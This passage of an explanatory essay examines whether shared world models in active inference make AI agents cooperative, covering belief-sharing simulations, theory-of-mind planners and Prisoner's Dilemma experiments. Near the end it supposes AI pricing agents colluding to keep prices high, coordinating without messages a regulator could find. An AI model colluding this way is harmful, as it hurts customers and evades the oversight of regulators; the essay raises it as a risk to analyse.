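In another simulation, four agents began with a strong but false belief that the object was at location 1. All of them eventually went there and did not see it, but still could not rule the location out. The researchers call this self-doubt, because the agents let messages from others override what they observe. When observations are 80 per cent reliable, failing to see the object once divides the odds on that location by four, while a message from a single companion who holds odds of 99 to 1 multiplies them by 99.

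To fix this, Çatal and colleagues had each agent share only its likelihood, meaning what its latest observation implied about the object's location, without its prior. The receiver can then treat the message as an extra observation. An agent with no new evidence doesn't change the other's belief, so in the example both probabilities stay at 0.6. When the researchers reran their two simulations this way, the echo chamber and the self-doubt disappeared.

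Across all combinations of starting points and object locations, agents that shared likelihoods found the object only about as often as agents that shared beliefs, though both groups did better than agents that did not communicate. The remedy also assumes that agents are honest and that their observations are independent. If two agents had read the same misleading sign, they would still count it twice.

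### A shared universe?

Albarracin and colleagues extend gluing to toposes. A topos is a category with both a spatial structure and its own internal logic, in which the truth of a statement can depend on place. In the topos of the flooded path, the truth value of "it is flooded here" would be the part of the path where that holds. Each agent's world model gives rise to a topos, and gluing these together would produce a "consensus topos". Albarracin and colleagues suggest in their introduction that the consensus topos may represent the external world, and later that it may be the agents' socially constructed understanding of that world. As in the echo chamber, that understanding can differ greatly from the world itself.

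The second referee thought it "a stretch" to say that agents with overlapping models share a universe, when they really "share properties and relationships". Albarracin and colleagues replied that an agent's internal world is a structured space and can therefore be modelled as a topos. They said they could then use topos theory to determine when two such worlds glue together, "assuming they somehow overlap". They added that their aim was to analyse the world "as understood to be shared" by a group.

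The reply is right that gluing takes more than overlap. The agents who gave b probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 had overlapping models that did not glue. But the world that agents understand to be shared may not be the one they live in, so the referee's doubt about the word "universe" stands. The reply also assumes the overlap. In the path example, we assumed that both agents meant the same place by b. Agents with separate internal states need a way to establish which of their states correspond.

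Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026) later addressed part of this problem in *From joint attention to shared symbols*. They asked how two agents can come to use the same words when neither can access the other's observations or internal states. They started with two agents attending to the same object from different viewpoints. Because the object causes both agents' observations, their internal states are statistically related. If objects fall into categories, an object's category can account for much of that relation, so it is a candidate for the meaning of a shared word.

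The agents settle on words through a naming game. One agent proposes a word for the object. The other compares how well that word and its current one fit its own internal state, and accepts or rejects the proposal accordingly. In an experiment with two views of ten scanned objects, this produced better categories and more agreement on words than a version in which the listener always accepted. As with self-doubt, it helped if agents did not let messages override their own evidence. A centralised method achieved still more agreement on words, but Taniguchi and colleagues detected no difference between the two methods in how well they recovered the categories.

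Their model assumes that both agents are attending to the same object, and does not explain how people become aware of each other's attention or come to share a goal. It covers perception and learning, and the researchers leave the choice of actions to future work.

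## Would shared protentions make AI systems cooperative?

An account of how agents come to share a world could matter for AI if sharing a world made artificial agents work well with each other and with people. Albarracin and colleagues' 2024 paper is about human social action. It does not argue that sharing a world would have this effect on AI, and it does not yet offer a testable model. Members of the same group at VERSES AI express this hope in other writing.

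### Where the hope comes from

In 2022 Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, several of whom later co-wrote the 2024 paper, published the white paper *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*. They imagined a network in which people and artificial agents pass beliefs to one another using a common modelling language and protocols. They expected the network's collective intelligence to rest on shared narratives and goals.

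Smithe also hopes that structured active inference can make agents safer. In this framework, an agent's interface determines which actions are possible in each state, so a policy is "typed", meaning that each action in it must be available when the agent is due to take it. A computer can check this before the agent acts. In the polynomial example, a typed policy could never have the agent walk through the door while it is shut. Smithe wants to write goals as formal predicates, which are statements that are true or false of a situation, or true to a degree. Designers could then withhold a goal from an agent until someone had certified the goal as safe within stated bounds, and a managing agent could pass formal specifications to the agents below it.

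A type check rules out only impossible actions, so a harmful action that is possible could still pass. Checking a policy against a predicate could do more, but the result would hold only in the agent's generative model, which Smithe distinguishes from the process in the environment that produces the observations. If the agent is wrong about which places flood, a proof that a route avoids every flooded place doesn't guarantee that the route is dry. Smithe announced this in 2024 as work in progress and promised a full paper.

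VERSES AI is no longer pursuing the plan. Its founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, resigned in February 2026 (VERSES AI, 2026). In June the company announced that it would stop all AI research and development because it was short of capital and too far from having a product that earned revenue (VERSES AI, 2026). Friston resigned as chief science officer. A company with a good idea can still run out of money, so the argument for cooperative AI has to be judged separately.

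Together, the white paper and the 2024 paper suggest roughly this argument: agents that share protentions can predict one another, predicting one another lets them coordinate, coordination leads to cooperation, and cooperation among AI systems serves people.

### Can agents predict each other because they share a model?

Shared background knowledge often helps agents predict each other. Drivers who have all learned what a red light means can expect each other to stop. But what an agent does also depends on what it wants. Someone who knows every street in a town still can't tell where a stranger is heading. Since the gluing criterion leaves preferences out, two agents could meet it without either having any idea what the other will do next.

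Agents can also predict each other without sharing a model. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work for assuming that all agents have the same generative model. The 2024 paper, which Pitliya co-wrote, describes shared protentions "in terms of a shared generative model". In the 2025 paper, the agent keeps separate beliefs about its own state, the world, the other agent's state, and what the other agent believes about the world.

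An agent can handle false beliefs if it keeps its own beliefs separate from those it attributes to another agent. Suppose someone moves an apple while the second agent is away. The first agent believes that the apple is in the new place and that the second believes it is in the old one, so it expects the second to search the old place. Their world models would not glue, because they disagree about a place both agents know, but the first agent still predicts the second correctly.

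The agent plans by building a tree of possible futures:

1. It works out what the other agent will probably do, given that agent's beliefs and preferences.
2. For each of those actions, it updates its own beliefs about the world and evaluates its own options.
3. It considers what it would then observe.
4. It considers what the other agent would observe, and how that agent's beliefs would change.
5. It works back through the tree and chooses its action, weighting each branch by how likely the other agent is to take it.

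This procedure starts with the other agent's preferences. In their experiments, Pitliya and colleagues gave the planning agent the other agent's goals and a fixed model of its behavior. An agent that meets a stranger would have to learn both.

### Does prediction lead to coordination?

Pitliya and colleagues tested their agent on two tasks, each on a three-by-three grid. In one, two agents started at opposite corners and had to swap places. The shortest route for both ran through the centre, and agents that entered the same cell became permanently stuck. Neither agent had a preference for avoiding collisions. Two agents without theory of mind both headed for the centre and got stuck. When one agent had theory of mind, it expected the other to take the centre and went round.

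In the other task, the agents looked for apples in the top and bottom rows. Both knew of an apple in the bottom right corner, and they started equally far from it. When neither agent had theory of mind, both went for that apple and only one ate. An agent with theory of mind left it to its companion and searched another cell, where it found another apple.

These results show that the planner can work, but not how often it does. Pitliya and colleagues describe individual runs and leave averages over many runs and statistical comparisons to future work. Luck could easily matter in the apple task, because new apples appeared with a probability of 25 per cent per step, so a cell that began empty had only about a 44 per cent chance of holding an apple after two steps.

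The comparison also used a weak baseline. The ordinary agents could see each other but treated each other's next move as random and planned as if they were alone. A much simpler agent that expected everyone to take the shortest path would also have avoided the collision. Both agents could see both positions perfectly in that task, so there were no false beliefs to reason about.

A bigger difficulty is that only one agent in each pair had theory of mind, and it modeled the other as an agent that does not model anyone. If both had been built this way, each would probably have expected the other to take the known apple, and both would have left it. People have the same trouble when they meet in a doorway and each steps aside for the other. A convention about who goes first helps them, and better prediction alone does not supply one. Pitliya and colleagues leave pairs in which both agents have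 theory of mind to later research, along with reasoning about what the other agent thinks one believes.

Interactive inference, an earlier model by Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2023), is closer to the idea of a shared goal. The agents have a joint task, such as pressing the same button or pressing different ones, but each is unsure which. Each watches where the other goes, updates its beliefs about the joint goal, and chooses actions that will make that goal clearer. Albarracin and colleagues cite this model to support the view that shared intentionality needs a shared representation of the goal. Pitliya and colleagues object that the model assumes the agents have the same goal from the start, and that its designers tailored it to a task where an agent's location reveals its goal.

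Both models support a link between prediction and coordination in tasks where the agents' goals conflict little. The swapping agents want different corners, so both can get what they want. In interactive inference, the agents only have to work out their shared goal.

### Does coordination lead to cooperation?

Like the passengers hurrying toward the last free seat, two good chess players want opposite results, even though they know the same rules, see the same board and predict each other several moves ahead.

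If the 2024 paper's "appropriate generative models" include preferences, as a defender could argue, then the account explains shared goals by requiring the agents to have them. Elsewhere Albarracin and colleagues write that agents can become aligned if they "share similar enough goals", which also assumes the goals.

Adding preferences to the comparison is difficult because they first have to be translated into statements about the common world. Two chess players each prefer "I win", so a test that compared their preferences in that form would find agreement. The conflict appears only when the preferences are translated into "White wins" and "Black wins". In a team, translation can instead reveal agreement, as with the two people at a table who want the same arrangement but see it from different positions. A gluing criterion for goals would need to include a rule for this translation. Treating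 the goal as a hidden state, as interactive inference does, would bring beliefs about the goal into the models being glued, but an agent can know what the group is trying to do and still want something else.

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, studied the difference between predicting a partner and caring about it. Their agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect each round. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

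An agent scores each action by

G = (1 − λ) · G(self) + λ · G(other)

where λ, the other-regarding weight, says how much the agent counts its partner's outcomes. A lower G is better. In these experiments, G(self) and G(other) are just the expected payoffs with the sign reversed, and some agents also valued learning about their partner. If *q* is the probability that the partner cooperates, then cooperating rather than defecting costs the agent 1 + q points and gains its partner 4 − q. The weighted advantage of cooperating is therefore

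λ(4 − q) − (1 − λ)(1 + q) = 5λ − 1 − q

The researchers compared agents with and without the ability to learn about their partner from its moves. Each pair played 100 rounds, choosing one round at a time, and the researchers averaged the results over 25 random seeds.

| Pair of agents | Share of rounds with mutual cooperation | Share with mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish (λ = 0), with no learning about the partner | 0.00 | 1.00 |
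| Both selfish (λ = 0), learning about the partner | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Both with λ = 0.6, learning about the partner | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Better prediction did not make the selfish agents more cooperative. It couldn't have, because at λ = 0 the advantage of cooperating is −1 − q, which is negative whatever the agent predicts. The experiment therefore illustrates the point more than it provides new evidence for it. Albarracin and colleagues say that any design that separates predicting a partner from valuing its outcomes should give the same result, whether or not it uses active inference.

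The selfish pairs are hard to reconcile with the idea that shared protentions produce cooperation. Both agents understand the game in the same way and can come to expect mutual defection, and that expectation is nearly always correct. The 2024 paper describes mutual predictability as a reduction in the group's free energy. By that measure the selfish pairs do well, even though they earn a third of what they could.

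Concern for the partner hurts an agent when the partner doesn't return it. Against a selfish partner, an agent with λ = 0.6 finished an average of 4.99 points per round behind. It earned almost nothing while the partner earned almost 5, and it could have earned 1 by defecting. Against a partner that always defected, the agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating. According to the formula, an agent needs a λ above 0.4 to cooperate with a partner who is certain to cooperate, but only above 0.2 with one who is certain to defect, because the defector gains more from the cooperation. The agents could infer how much their partner cared about them but couldn't adjust their own λ in response. Albarracin and colleagues say that adding this ability is the natural next step.

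Looking ahead can also lead agents to cooperate, with less concern for the partner. Albarracin and colleagues had agents with λ = 0.3 play against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. Considering the next round as well as the current one raised the agents' cooperation rate from 47 to 94.7 per cent and their average payoff from 2.37 to 2.93.

The payoffs imply that a completely selfish agent would do the same if it knew how tit-for-tat works. Suppose the partner is about to cooperate. Cooperating now and defecting in the next round earns 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting in both earns 5 + 1 = 6. So the agent cooperates, planning to defect in the next round. When that round comes, it looks two rounds ahead again and postpones defecting for the same reason.

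So prediction can produce cooperation without concern, provided the agent looks ahead and its partner responds to what it does. Looking ahead slightly reduced cooperation with partners that respond only weakly. When both agents had λ = 0.4, mutual cooperation fell from 52.9 to 46.1 per cent when one of them planned three rounds instead of one. None of these differences depends on whether the agents' world models fit together.

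### Does cooperation among AI systems serve people?

Suppose the two players are shops that use AI to set prices, and "cooperating" means keeping prices high. The shops earn the most in total if neither undercuts the other. Agents with λ = 0.6 would keep prices high in about 95 per cent of rounds, and customers would pay more. The formula gives weight to the partner but not to customers or anyone else outside the pair.

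*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) calls this kind of failure collusion, meaning cooperation that is undesirable for others. It distinguishes collusion from miscoordination, where agents with the same goals fail to act together, and from conflict, where agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ.

Shared protentions are most relevant to miscoordination. Agents with compatible models of a room or a road are less likely to get in each other's way, although agents in an echo chamber would coordinate around a false belief. The proposal offers little against conflict because it has no account of how agents with opposed preferences settle. Shared protentions could also make collusion easier, because two pricing agents that anticipate each other well enough don't need to exchange messages that a regulator could find.

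Research on cooperative AI covers a wider set of problems than Albarracin and colleagues' 2024 paper. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) groups the abilities that agents need under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The 2024 paper is mostly about understanding, with some attention to communication as a way to reach consensus.

Commitment matters because two selfish players could each get 3 points instead of 1 if both could bind themselves to cooperate. A polynomial interface can describe an agent that has given up an option, but it does not give the agent a reason to do so or its partner a way to confirm it. Smithe's verified policies might help if agents could check one another's, but rivals could just as easily use them to collude, for example by verifying promises never to undercut each other.

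Institutions can change the incentives directly. If an outside authority fined every defection by more than 2 points, a selfish player would do better by cooperating whatever its partner did. The players would need to know about the fine, but they would not need a λ above zero. In the case of the two shops, the authority would instead fine them for keeping prices high together. Someone has to decide which kind of cooperation to reward, and that requires a view about the interests of people outside the game. Smithe's predicates could express such a view once people had agreed on it, but the agents could not find it by gluing their world models together.
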